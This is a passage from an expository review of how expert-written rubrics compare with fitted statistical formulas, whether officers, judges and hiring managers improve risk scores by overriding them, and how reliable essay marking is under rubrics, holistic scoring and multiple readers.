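The MMPI study suggests that outcome data improved the fitted formula mainly by showing which scales to add, subtract or leave out. Goldberg had published a simple formula that adds three of the 11 scales, subtracts two and ignores the other six. It weights the five scales equally, yet its validity was 0.44, almost as high as that of the best weighted sum of all 11. Goldberg had derived the formula in an earlier study of the same collection of profiles, so the 0.44 may be slightly too high.

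### What carries over to a rubric

A rubric that experts write combines the evidence as consistently as a fitted formula does, but raters can still disagree about whether an essay's argument is "clear" or a manager shows "leadership".

Crude weights are also good enough for rubrics that experts write, provided that the criteria are relevant and scored in the right direction. A committee writing a rubric for people or AI systems is probably wasting most of its time if it spends an hour arguing over whether a criterion deserves 5 points or 10, unless that criterion is far more important than the others.

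The evidence for fitted formulas doesn't show that the items in an expert-written rubric predict anything. In the lens model, a perfectly consistent rule has a validity of G × Re. If Re is 0.7, a committee's rule has a validity of 0.56 when its G is 0.8, but only 0.21 when its G is 0.3. The committee can't tell from its own scores which of these rules it has, even if it applies the rule perfectly.

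Experts' lists often contain items that predict poorly when tested. Hanson and Bussière (1996), in *Predictors of Sexual Offender Recidivism*, collected 61 data sets on whether sexual offenders reoffended. Of the 165 variables researchers had thought worth testing, only about a third had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.10 with reoffending. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2004), in *Predictors of Sexual Recidivism*, reviewed 95 studies of more than 31,000 offenders. Deviant sexual interests and an antisocial way of life predicted new sexual offenses, but denying the crime and lacking empathy for the victim, which treatment programs commonly worked on, had little or no relation to new sexual offenses.

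A committee of thoughtful clinicians could easily have put denial and lack of empathy near the top of a rubric because they sound important, and a colleague reading it would have agreed. Both items would then have added noise to every score. A fitted rule would have given them a weight near zero or dropped them.

The usual actuarial method takes features from experts and weights them using outcome data. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* describes researchers asking experts which features they look at, then fitting a statistical model that uses those features to predict the outcome. Experts who write a rubric also choose the features, but nobody fits the weights to outcomes.

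A rubric also lacks a known error rate. Burgess's table showed the Illinois parole board that 1.5 percent of the men in the top group had violated parole. A rubric score of 80 out of 100 has no such meaning until somebody follows up the people or work that scored 80. A strict definition of an actuarial scale, which goes back to Meehl, requires both these rates and a fixed way of adding up the items. Many scales in daily use don't meet the second requirement.

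An expert-written rubric can still be a good rule. Virginia Apgar, a doctor, chose the five signs in the Apgar score for newborn babies and gave them equal weights. She chose well, but showing how well required outcome data. In 2001 Brian Casey, Donald McIntire and Kenneth Leveno compared the scores of some 132,000 babies born at term with what happened to them. Of those who scored 0 to 3 five minutes after birth, 244 in every 1,000 died within a month, compared with 0.2 in every 1,000 of those who scored 7 to 10.

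Dawes says he made up a rule on the spot when a doctor in a bar asked whether a formula could predict how well he and his wife got along. The rule was the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. In data on 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they made love, and only two of the 30 happy ones did. In a later study of 27 couples, the difference correlated at 0.40 with ratings of happiness, while neither rate alone was a statistically significant predictor. No one had fitted the weights, but Dawes had picked two relevant items and got their directions right.

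### Expert-written and fitted rules compared

Researchers have compared fitted formulas and expert-written rubrics with expert judgment far more often than with each other. Child protection is one of the few fields where researchers have compared the two directly. *Relative Validity of Actuarial--and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems* (Baird and Wagner, 2000) compared tools whose items experts had agreed on with a tool built from past cases and their outcomes. The fitted tool was better at separating families at high risk of future abuse or neglect from those at low risk. A companion study, *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services* (Baird, Wagner and colleagues, 2001), found that people using the fitted tool also agreed with one another more than people using the other tools did.

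The fitted tool differed from the consensus systems in both its items and how it combined them. It added up its items, while caseworkers using the consensus systems rated the items on the experts' list and then used their own judgment to decide the level of risk. Either difference could explain why the consensus systems did worse, so the result doesn't show how a simple sum of the experts' items would have done. Baird and Wagner also worked for an organization that develops fitted tools for child protection agencies.

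The research on sexual offenders comes closer to a fair comparison. The 2009 meta-analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that fitted rules did better than structured and unaided judgment. It also has a separate category for scales that add up a fixed list of items but give no reoffending rates. These scales predicted new sexual offenses about as well as the fitted rules, with AUCs of about 0.68 for both. The comparison is indirect, since different studies tested different scales on different offenders. Still, it suggests that a good list with simple weights predicts nearly as well as a fitted rule.

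Similarly, the total score on the HCR-20 predicted violence about as well as fitted tools did. In both cases, though, the developers chose items with the help of published studies of who had reoffended, even if no one had used such data to set the weights. These results therefore support rubrics that experts write after reading research on outcomes more strongly than rubrics that experts write in fields where no one has done that research.

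Two versions of APACHE, a score used in intensive care, allow a comparison between points set by experts and weights fitted to data. Doctors set the points in APACHE-II largely by clinical judgment, and it did worse than a specialist at the bedside. APACHE-III, whose weights were fitted to the records of more than 17,000 patients, did better than doctors. But the list of items also changed, and different studies tested the two versions against different doctors, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to fitting.

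In lending, the best crude rule used a single figure, so it hardly counts as a rubric. Dawes points out that the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities sorted 80 percent of the firms in Libby's study correctly, and only nine of the 43 loan officers did better. Libby also found that most officers outperformed the models built from their own decisions, a rare result. Goldberg then reanalyzed the data after rescaling some very lopsided ratios, and found that 72 percent of the models did better than the officers. An expert-written rule also depends on how its author scales the items. If every extra million dollars of assets added a point, a few giant firms would dominate the score.

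### The strongest case on each side, and a test

Supporters of expert-written rubrics can argue that this research doesn't show that weights must be fitted to outcomes. Models of judges, random weights and equal weights all did at least as well as most judges, and none of their weights came from outcomes. Wittman chose the weights for an electroshock scale by judgment, and the scale did far better than psychiatrists. Requiring fitted weights would also rule out formulas for the many decisions that have no measurable outcome. Dawes gives the example of choosing graduate students who will have fulfilling careers. No one could measure that outcome for 20 years, even if people agreed on what a fulfilling career was. His advice was to list the qualities that probably help, measure them and add them up.

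He also describes a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet. The answers reduced to three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each criterion. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the criteria, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The winning bullet was better at stopping an attacker than the one the police were using, and less likely to cause serious injury. The city council and the other parties accepted it. All but eight of the bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

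The Denver rubric settled what people wanted, which no data on outcomes could have done. The experts' ratings of each bullet were still predictions that could have been wrong.

Critics can reply that the successes all depend on items that somebody had good reason to trust. Dawes and Corrigan's random weights worked on test scores and grades, which researchers already knew to predict academic success. If the items on a list are irrelevant, or several of them point the wrong way, applying the list consistently repeats the same mistakes in every case. An inconsistent expert gets some of those cases right by accident, and may notice that an item isn't working. Researchers are also more likely to publish a scale that predicts something than one that doesn't, so the expert-written rules in the literature are probably better than the average unpublished rubric.

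The critics have the stronger case where nobody has checked the items, and the supporters do where the items come from good research on outcomes. In the second situation, a fitted formula and an expert rubric can also be combined. Donald Rubin studied how 82 law schools could best combine college grades and admission test scores to predict students' results. Each school had too few students to estimate its own weights reliably, and common weights ignored real differences between schools. Weights between a school's own and the common ones generally predicted new students' results better than either. A committee could adjust its rubric in the same way, starting with the experts' weights and changing them as outcomes come in. Dawes and colleagues would also let outcomes decide the weight of new items, even an interviewer's overall liking for a person.

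To measure how much accuracy an unfitted rubric loses, researchers would have to test fitted and unfitted rules on the same cases. Experts would write criteria and weights for, say, 2,000 applicants or patients without seeing any outcomes. Raters would score every case on those criteria and on a wider pool of possible items. Once the outcomes were known, statisticians would use half of the cases to fit new weights to the experts' criteria and to build another rule from the whole pool. They would then test all three rules, along with the experts' overall impressions, on the other half.

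Comparing the experts' rule with the same criteria under fitted weights would show how much accuracy the crude weights lose. Comparing that refitted rule with the one built from the whole pool would show how much is lost by choosing criteria without data. If the first loss is small and the second is large, as the MMPI study suggests, committees should spend less time debating how many points each criterion gets and more time checking which criteria predict anything.

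## Do experts improve a risk score by overriding it?

Many correctional agencies that use a risk score let staff override it. The score assigns a person a risk level, which determines how closely an officer supervises them. An officer who overrides the score chooses a different level. Both levels stay on file, so researchers can later check which one predicted better.

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). They score 15 items on matters such as criminal history, employment and drug use, for a total of 0 to 18 points. Up to 5 points means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, describe two ways officers can override these levels. Policy overrides are for people convicted of sex offenses, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness,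 and young people with long records. Discretionary overrides can rest on anything else, but the officer must justify them in writing. A supervisor must approve either kind.

The Level of Service Inventory and its successors, which are common in Canada and the United States, work in a similar way. In one version, the LS/CMI, the total from the first section sets the risk level. Assessors can justify an override with other facts recorded in later sections, such as the person's experience in prison. According to *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, a guide from the tool's publisher, MHS, the manual says assessors should override fewer than 10 percent of cases and record their reasons.

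Supporters of overrides argue that no list of items is complete. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) gives the example of a woman who scores as high risk but is physically incapacitated, a case of Meehl's "broken leg". Supporters also cite less decisive facts, such as how a young person behaves toward officials. In structured professional judgment the expert sets the level of risk, whereas an officer considering an override starts with a level set by a formula and has to improve on it.

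### The more-than-half test

Officers who reverse a tool's yes-or-no verdicts have to meet the same condition as the caseworker who looked for exceptions among Allport's delinquents: the tool must have been wrong in more than half of the cases they reverse. If an officer reverses n verdicts, and the tool was wrong in a share w of them, the number of correct verdicts changes by

n × (2w − 1)

To improve on a tool's 70 percent accuracy by overriding it, an officer has to find a group of cases in which the tool does much worse than usual.

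Most tools have more than two levels, so researchers usually compare the AUC of the original levels with the AUC of the levels after overrides. If they calculate the AUC only among people with overrides, they can miss an important kind of error. For example, if an officer moves 100 people up one level each, their order stays the same, and so does the AUC, even if none of them belonged at the higher level. A good study therefore also compares people with overrides to everyone else.

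### Accuracy before and after overrides

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025), published in *Psychology, Public Policy, and Law*, covers 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people. In the studies that analyzed people with overrides separately, the AUC for those people was 0.674 for the original risk levels and 0.593 after officers changed them. The officers' levels were less accurate than the original ones, though still better than guessing.

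Orton and colleagues studied 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors overrode the risk tool, the LS/CMI, in 15.4 percent of cases, and 94.1 percent of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original levels. One of the researchers, Stephen Wormith, had helped write the LS/CMI and received royalties from it, so he had an interest in the score looking accurate, although the override is also part of the tool.

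Excessive caution can't explain all of the loss in accuracy. In a 2018 study by Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent, assessors in Canada overrode 237 of 3,646 cases and lowered the risk level in 144 of those 237, yet the AUC among people with overrides fell. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) found that the original risk levels of young people in Ohio predicted better than the adjusted ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Staff had overridden only about 7 percent of the cases, so the two sets of levels were nearly the same.

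The much larger federal study by Cohen and colleagues followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers overrode the PCRA for 27,480 of them, almost always to a higher risk level.

| Type of override | People | Percent with a new arrest | AUC, original level | AUC, after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offense policy | 12,321 | 13.6 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 23.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
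| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 15.0 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 15.0 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The 0.51 for sex offenses is weak evidence about how well officers judge individuals, because they moved 93 percent of that group to the highest level. A level that nearly everyone shares can't separate those who will reoffend from those who won't. The discretionary overrides are a fairer test of expertise, and they reduced predictive accuracy less.

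Nearly all of the people whom officers moved to the low/moderate level at their discretion came from the low level, and 7.6 percent of them had a new arrest. The rate was 20.6 percent among people with discretionary overrides whom the PCRA itself had rated low/moderate. So the people whom officers moved up behaved much as their original low-risk rating predicted.

Cohen and colleagues also matched people with overrides to people without them who had similar PCRA scores, age, sex, race and court district. Among matched people at the same final level, the odds of a new arrest were 57 percent lower for those with an override. An earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original level. If officers had picked out people more dangerous than their scores indicated, those people should have reoffended more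 often than others with the same original level.

The officers' written reasons suggest why this happened. In more than half of discretionary overrides, officers cited something the PCRA already measures, and in a quarter they cited substance abuse, which is one of those factors. An officer who raises a person's risk level because of a long criminal record is counting the record twice.

### Sexual offenders

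Officers override risk scores most often when someone has committed a sexual offense. In *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied 1,905 sexual offenders and 24,245 other offenders in Canada. Officers overrode the LS/CMI risk score for 35.1 percent of the sexual offenders and 15.1 percent of the others. In a smaller Canadian study of young people by Fred Schmidt and colleagues, the figures were 74 and 41.6 percent, and every override raised the risk level. In both studies, predictions were less accurate after the overrides.

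Officers treat sexual offenders differently because they doubt that a general tool works for this group and because they consider a new sexual offense much worse than most crimes. The doubt seems mistaken, since the LS/CMI's scores before overrides had an AUC of 0.77 for any new offense by sexual offenders and 0.74 for a new sexual offense. The seriousness of sexual offenses would justify the overrides if they helped to predict those offenses, but they made those predictions worse too. *Years of Predicting Dangerously* reviews five studies in which evaluators adjusted risk scores for sexual reoffending, and concludes that the adjustments didn't improve accuracy and often reduced it.

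A 2007 report by Karl Hanson and colleagues found that one kind of override did help. It covered 997 men under supervision for sexual offenses in Canada, Alaska and Iowa, who were scored on a tool called the Static-99. Accuracy rose when officers based their overrides on risk factors from a second tested instrument. When officers overrode scores as they saw fit, they agreed poorly on when to do so, and accuracy fell slightly.

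This fits with *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction* (2011), which found that each of three sexual offense scales improved predictions made with the others, even though their items overlap. In both cases, the improvement came from adding evidence that researchers had already tested. A formula could add the second score just as well, so the result supports using two instruments more than it supports expert discretion.

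Experts can also be good at noticing when a tool has malfunctioned. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. They reported in 2020 that the hotline's workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong.

### When supervision changes the outcome

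If extra supervision prevents a crime, a correct override will look like a mistake, just as successful treatment can make a correct "high risk" rating look wrong. Extra supervision can also make an override look right, because an officer who sees someone every week may discover offenses that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Cohen and colleagues reduced this second problem by leaving out arrests for technical violations, such as breaking a condition of supervision.

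Their answer to the first problem doesn't work. They point out that 15.0 percent of people with overrides had a new arrest, whether they are sorted by original or adjusted level. Both figures count the same arrests of the same people, so they would match no matter how many crimes the extra supervision had prevented. We would need to know how many of these people would have been arrested if they had been supervised at their original level.

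Assamidanov and Powell (*Striking a Balance*, 2023) tried to estimate how overrides affected reoffending in Georgia. They studied 8,352 parolees whose risk scores were next to a cutoff between supervision levels. Parolees whom officers had moved to a higher level were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years, depending on what the researchers controlled for. Moving parolees to a lower level made no clear difference. They describe the assignment of officers to parolees as random.

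But the officers still chose whom to move, and the study compares the people they chose with the people they didn't. Assamidanov and Powell expect this to hide some of the benefit, because officers presumably moved up the more dangerous people. The data don't clearly support this assumption. Parolees whom officers moved up had more violent arrests on average, but they were also older and had fewer drug and property arrests, which usually predicts less reoffending. The lower arrest rate could come from closer supervision, the kind of people officers picked, or both. A stronger design would compare everyone assigned to officers who often raise the level with everyone assigned to officers who rarely do.

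Even if supervision caused the whole difference in Georgia, an effect of that size would be too small to explain why the federal overrides look wrong. The largest Georgia estimate was a drop of 8 points from about 62 percent, a relative drop of 13 percent. If the federal officers were right that the people they moved to low/moderate belonged there, about 21 percent of those people would have been rearrested without the extra supervision, but only 7.6 percent were. To account for that gap, supervision would have had to prevent more than 60 percent of the arrests. The two systems differ, but prevention probably explains only a small part of the apparent errors.

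### When officers want something other than accuracy

An officer who leaves someone at low risk may take the blame if that person commits a serious crime, but is unlikely to be blamed for supervising a harmless person too closely. Some officers therefore use overrides to get the level of supervision they want, even when they don't dispute the prediction. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, examined 15,744 offenders in Quebec and concluded that overrides came from a perceived gap between predicting risk and managing it. Low-risk people serving a sentence for a violent or sexual crime who had an intimidating or controlling manner were ten times more likely than others to have their level raised. Some federal officers gave workload as a reason for overrides, for example when a person had to wear a location monitor.

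Judges also seem to respond to how a decision will look. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that bail judges made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more often in borderline cases when they received a recommendation for leniency, likely because the recommendation protects the judge somewhat if something goes wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. This made little difference to how many defendants misbehaved.

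An override that is wrong more often than right can still be justified, because missing a reoffender may be worse than supervising someone needlessly. If it is k times as bad, and supervision works, raising a person's risk level is worthwhile when their chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + k). If k is 5, that threshold is about 17 percent. Only 7 percent of the low-risk people whom federal officers moved up had a new arrest, so k would have to be above 13 to justify those overrides.

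An agency that wants to be more cautious can also lower the cutoffs for everyone. The federal officers moved about 6,000 people from the lowest level straight to the highest, while the PCRA had rated about 57,000 people as moderate risk. If the same number of people had been moved up from the moderate group instead, the highest level would have included more people who went on to reoffend. To separate an expert's skill from caution, researchers have to compare the expert with an equally cautious tool.

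### Bail judges and missing outcomes

Researchers can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. If judges detain the most dangerous people at each score, those they release will behave better than the score predicts, and a study that counts only released defendants will make the tool look too good. The bias reverses if judges detain the wrong people.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The law allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

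The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, the alternative was to release the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants the same way as the tool would do exactly as well as the tool, even if the judge was stricter or more lenient.

To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers relied on the court's practice of assigning cases more or less at random among judges working the same shift. Judges on a shift therefore see similar defendants, and some release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for defendants below that score against the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's value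 there estimates the share who would have missed court or been arrested again if every defendant below that score had been released. The researchers repeated this for a range of scores.

An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Without the random assignment, the data would show only that somewhere between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

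Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or had a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. Taken literally, this means that the judges detained people who were safer than average. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. The 69 percent figure is also rough, with a margin of nearly 30 points. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is much firmer, and it held when the researchers counted only new arrests or gave more weight to serious crimes.

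The other 10 percent of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the tool. Their success doesn't seem to be luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted those in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. The better judges had no more experience than the others. They overrode the tool about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts outside the score. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime.

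So some judges are skilled at overriding the score, but they are hard to identify because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to name the best six with confidence. Judges who had worked in law enforcement did worse, and no other background clearly predicted performance.

### Hiring managers who ignored a test

Employers have a similar problem, because they never find out how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The main outcome was how long hires stayed, which mattered because half left within about 100 days and the firms spent weeks training them.

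An "exception" was a case in which a manager hired one applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has passed over two green applicants for a yellow one, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made six, the most possible, so the manager's exception rate is two sixths, or 33 percent. The average exception rate in the study was 22 percent.

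Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more of them should have had better hires. Among 445 managers and 91,000 hires, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than another's at the same location hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. The lower figure also adjusts for differences in the managers' applicants.

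Managers had not chosen their exception rates at random. The data also did not show job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held in groups with enough green applicants to fill every job, where this error is less likely.

They also had partial evidence on the missing outcomes, because some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired there in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed 14 percent longer than that applicant did, and yellows stayed 12 percent longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much. The managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity either, since those who made more exceptions did not hire more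 productive workers. In more complex jobs, a manager's own impressions may be more useful.

### Rules for limiting overrides

The evidence supports limiting overrides but probably not banning them. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers who can't override scores might supervise low-risk people more closely anyway, or change their answers to individual items to get the total they want. Changing the answers would be worse than an open override because it would corrupt the score and leave no record of the disagreement.

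Written reasons, a supervisor's approval and a cap on overrides are the usual safeguards, and they are sensible but not sufficient. The federal system required reasons and approval, and accuracy still fell. A cap limits the number of bad overrides but doesn't improve the ones that remain. Suggested caps range from 2 or 3 percent of cases to 10 percent, but no research has established the best figure. Assessors in Ontario overrode the score in 15.4 percent of cases, well above the LS/CMI manual's limit.

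A stricter rule would accept only reasons that the tool doesn't already count. An officer could cite a disabling illness or the result of a second tested instrument, but not drug use that is already in the score. Agencies should also stop using overrides for whole groups. If they suspect that a tool underestimates the risk of sexual offenders, they can test it on past sexual offenders and change the formula if it does. Agencies should check overrides for bias too. According to MHS, a 2022 study of young people in Quebec found that assessors were more likely to raise the risk level for Black youths than for white youths.

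Agencies should log the original level, the new level, the reason and the outcome of every override, then work out how often each kind of reason proved right. Judging individual officers takes longer. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 25 of 40 reversals right about 8 percent of the time, so an officer with 25 right may have been lucky. An agency that pools its officers' records can learn much sooner which reasons to accept, and over several years it could give more freedom to officers with good records.

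### A decisive trial

Randomizing the overrides would settle most of what remains uncertain. An officer would record the proposed risk level, the reason for it and an estimate of the chance of reoffending. A computer would then randomly select half of the proposed overrides to apply and leave the other cases at the tool's level. Officers could exempt cases they considered too dangerous to randomize, such as one in which the person has made a specific threat, and the researchers would report those cases separately.

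The trial would separate two questions that existing studies mix together, whether officers recognize danger that the score misses and whether extra supervision prevents crime. People whose override did not take effect would get the same supervision as others with the same score, so if they reoffended more often, the officers had seen a real danger. Comparing them with people whose override took effect would show whether the extra supervision prevented crime. Researchers should count arrests by police as well as offenses that victims report or offenders admit in confidential interviews, so that closer supervision doesn't distort the count.

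The trial would need about 900 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in reoffending from 20 to 15 percent. Federal officers made about 2,700 discretionary overrides a year during the period Cohen and colleagues studied. At that rate, the federal system could enroll enough people in eight months and have results two years later.

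## Do rubrics beat expert impressions when no outcome can check either?

Researchers can check a parole prediction against later arrests, but they can usually check an essay mark only against other people's marks. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they had no common criteria. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven different grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31.

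The number of different grades overstates how much the readers disagreed, because with 53 readers almost any paper will get an unusual grade from somebody. Even if the readers' grades had correlated at 0.80, a paper would typically have received about five different grades. The correlation is a better measure of agreement, but at 0.31 it was still low.

Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, a method that groups readers whose grades tend to rise and fall together, and found five "schools of thought". One school cared most about ideas, and the others about organization, style, wording, or mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. These schools accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards, but more than half of the variation in grades came from random error or individual readers' personal tastes. An earlier study of 20 readers and 38 essays, Torgerson and Green's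 *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), found considerable general agreement and three weak groups that could have been due to chance.

Suppose a paper has original ideas and dreadful spelling. A reader who grades mainly on ideas gives it 8, and a reader who grades mainly on mechanics gives it 4. A panel with four readers of the first kind and one of the second will average 7.2, and a panel with the proportions reversed will average 4.8. No later event can show which panel was right, because someone first has to decide how much spelling matters.

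More agreement wouldn't answer that question, but low agreement limits how good a mark can be. A score's expected correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For one of these readers, that limit was about 0.56.

### Scoring each criterion or the whole

A rubric sets in advance how much each quality counts. In analytic scoring, the marker scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) reproduces part of a mark scheme for the GCSE, the exam that students in England usually take at 16. Vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and punctuation together earn up to 16 marks, in four levels. At the second level, worth 5 to 8 marks, spelling is "generally accurate", and at the fourth, vocabulary is "precise and subtle". The marker chooses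 a level and then a mark within it. The marker does the same for content and organization on a separate six-level scale, then adds the two marks.

In holistic scoring, the marker gives an essay one mark for overall quality. Supporters think good writing is more than a sum of countable features and that only well-trained readers can recognize it. Holistic scoring is also faster. A guide to rubrics from HEQCO (2020), a government agency that advises on higher education in Ontario, says that analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging individual students, while holistic ones are thought to be easier and cheaper for large assessments that describe a whole population.

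Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, written for the task, and accompanied by examples or training for markers. They did not find that a rubric by itself makes scoring more valid. A later survey, *A review of rubric use in higher education*, also found that rubrics can lead raters to a "relatively common interpretation" of students' work, and called for more attention to validity.

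Exam boards in England write rubrics with detailed descriptions of each level, train markers, and check for drift by slipping essays that senior examiners have already marked into each marker's pile. Walland and Benton report that this has not worked as well as the boards hoped. A rubric can resolve the dispute between the ideas school and the mechanics school by giving each a fixed share of the marks, but it can't make a marker consistent from one day to the next, or make two markers agree on whether vocabulary is "precise". More detailed mark schemes may also narrow what schools teach.

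### What more readers add

Averaging several readers reduces random error without anyone having to agree on criteria. Suppose half of the variation in one reader's marks comes from real differences between the essays, and the other half from the reader's own errors. The reliability of these marks is 0.50. When two readers mark independently, their errors partly cancel out, and the error in their average has half the variance. Reliability is then 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. With four readers it is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.80. For k readers who each have reliability r, the general formula, named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, is

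reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Readers | Starting from 0.31 | Starting from 0.50 | Starting from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A second reader helps most when single readers are unreliable. This may partly explain why, as Walland and Benton note, recent studies find smaller benefits from double marking than older ones did.

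By the same formula, the average of Diederich's 53 readers had a reliability of about 0.96. Another 53 people from the same six fields would have ranked the papers almost identically, because their mix of tastes would have been about the same. Averaging removes only the errors that differ from reader to reader.

### The halo effect

Averaging one reader's scores on four criteria is unlikely to be as good as averaging the scores of four readers, because of the halo effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too closely related to be believable. An officer who liked a man overall rated him highly on everything. Similarly, a marker who likes an essay's first page may score its organization and spelling too generously.

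Suppose all four criteria reflect the same underlying quality, and a reader's score on any one of them has a reliability of 0.50, the same as a single overall mark would have. Let h be the share of the reader's error that comes from a general impression and so affects all four scores alike. The rest of the error averages out over the four criteria, but the halo does not:

reliability = 1 / (1 + h + (1 − h) / 4)

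| Scoring | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One reader, one overall mark | 0.50 |
| One reader, four criteria, no halo | 0.80 |
| One reader, four criteria, half the error is halo | 0.62 |
| Two readers, one overall mark each | 0.67 |
| Two readers, four criteria each, half the error is halo | 0.76 |

In this example, a second reader improves reliability more than a four-line rubric does once halo makes up more than a third of the error. A committee may also mistake halo for a sign that the rubric is working, because halo raises the correlation between one reader's scores on different criteria. Scores on two criteria would correlate at 0.50 with no halo and at 0.75 if half the error is halo.

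Critics also say that holistic raters read hastily and let their first impressions decide the mark, according to Gardiner (2004) in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*. A rubric reduces this problem only if the marker considers each criterion afresh. Giving each criterion to a different reader would prevent one reader's overall impression from influencing all the scores, but several people would have to read every essay.

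The example leaves out the main strength of rubrics, which is that they settle what should count. A rubric may help more than a second reader if readers disagree mostly because they value different things, but a second reader probably helps more if they are mostly careless or inconsistent. Cost also matters. Walland and Benton cite a review by Michelle Meadows and Lucy Billington, which reports that several markers working from overall impressions could be more reliable than one marker scoring analytically. Walland and Benton also propose a compromise called levels-only marking, in which markers choose a level for each criterion without choosing a mark within it. Earlier research found that this loses little information, and the time saved could allow for more markers.

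### Sadler's case against lists

The Australian education researcher D. Royce Sadler has argued since the 1980s that no list written in advance can capture quality. A teacher may find an essay brilliant and then discover that its rubric scores add up to a mediocre grade. Sadler thinks the overall judgment deserves more trust, because the rubric contains only a few of the many qualities that could matter. Some become relevant only when a particular piece of work brings them to mind. A rubric for a history essay probably won't mention humor, but a marker would have to consider it in an essay with a joke in every paragraph.

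Criteria also overlap, so a muddled paragraph can lose marks under both "clarity" and "organization". Words such as "clear" get their meaning from examples that experienced teachers share, so a longer definition only adds more words to interpret. Sadler would rather have students and teachers judge many complete pieces of work together and discuss their reasons afterwards.

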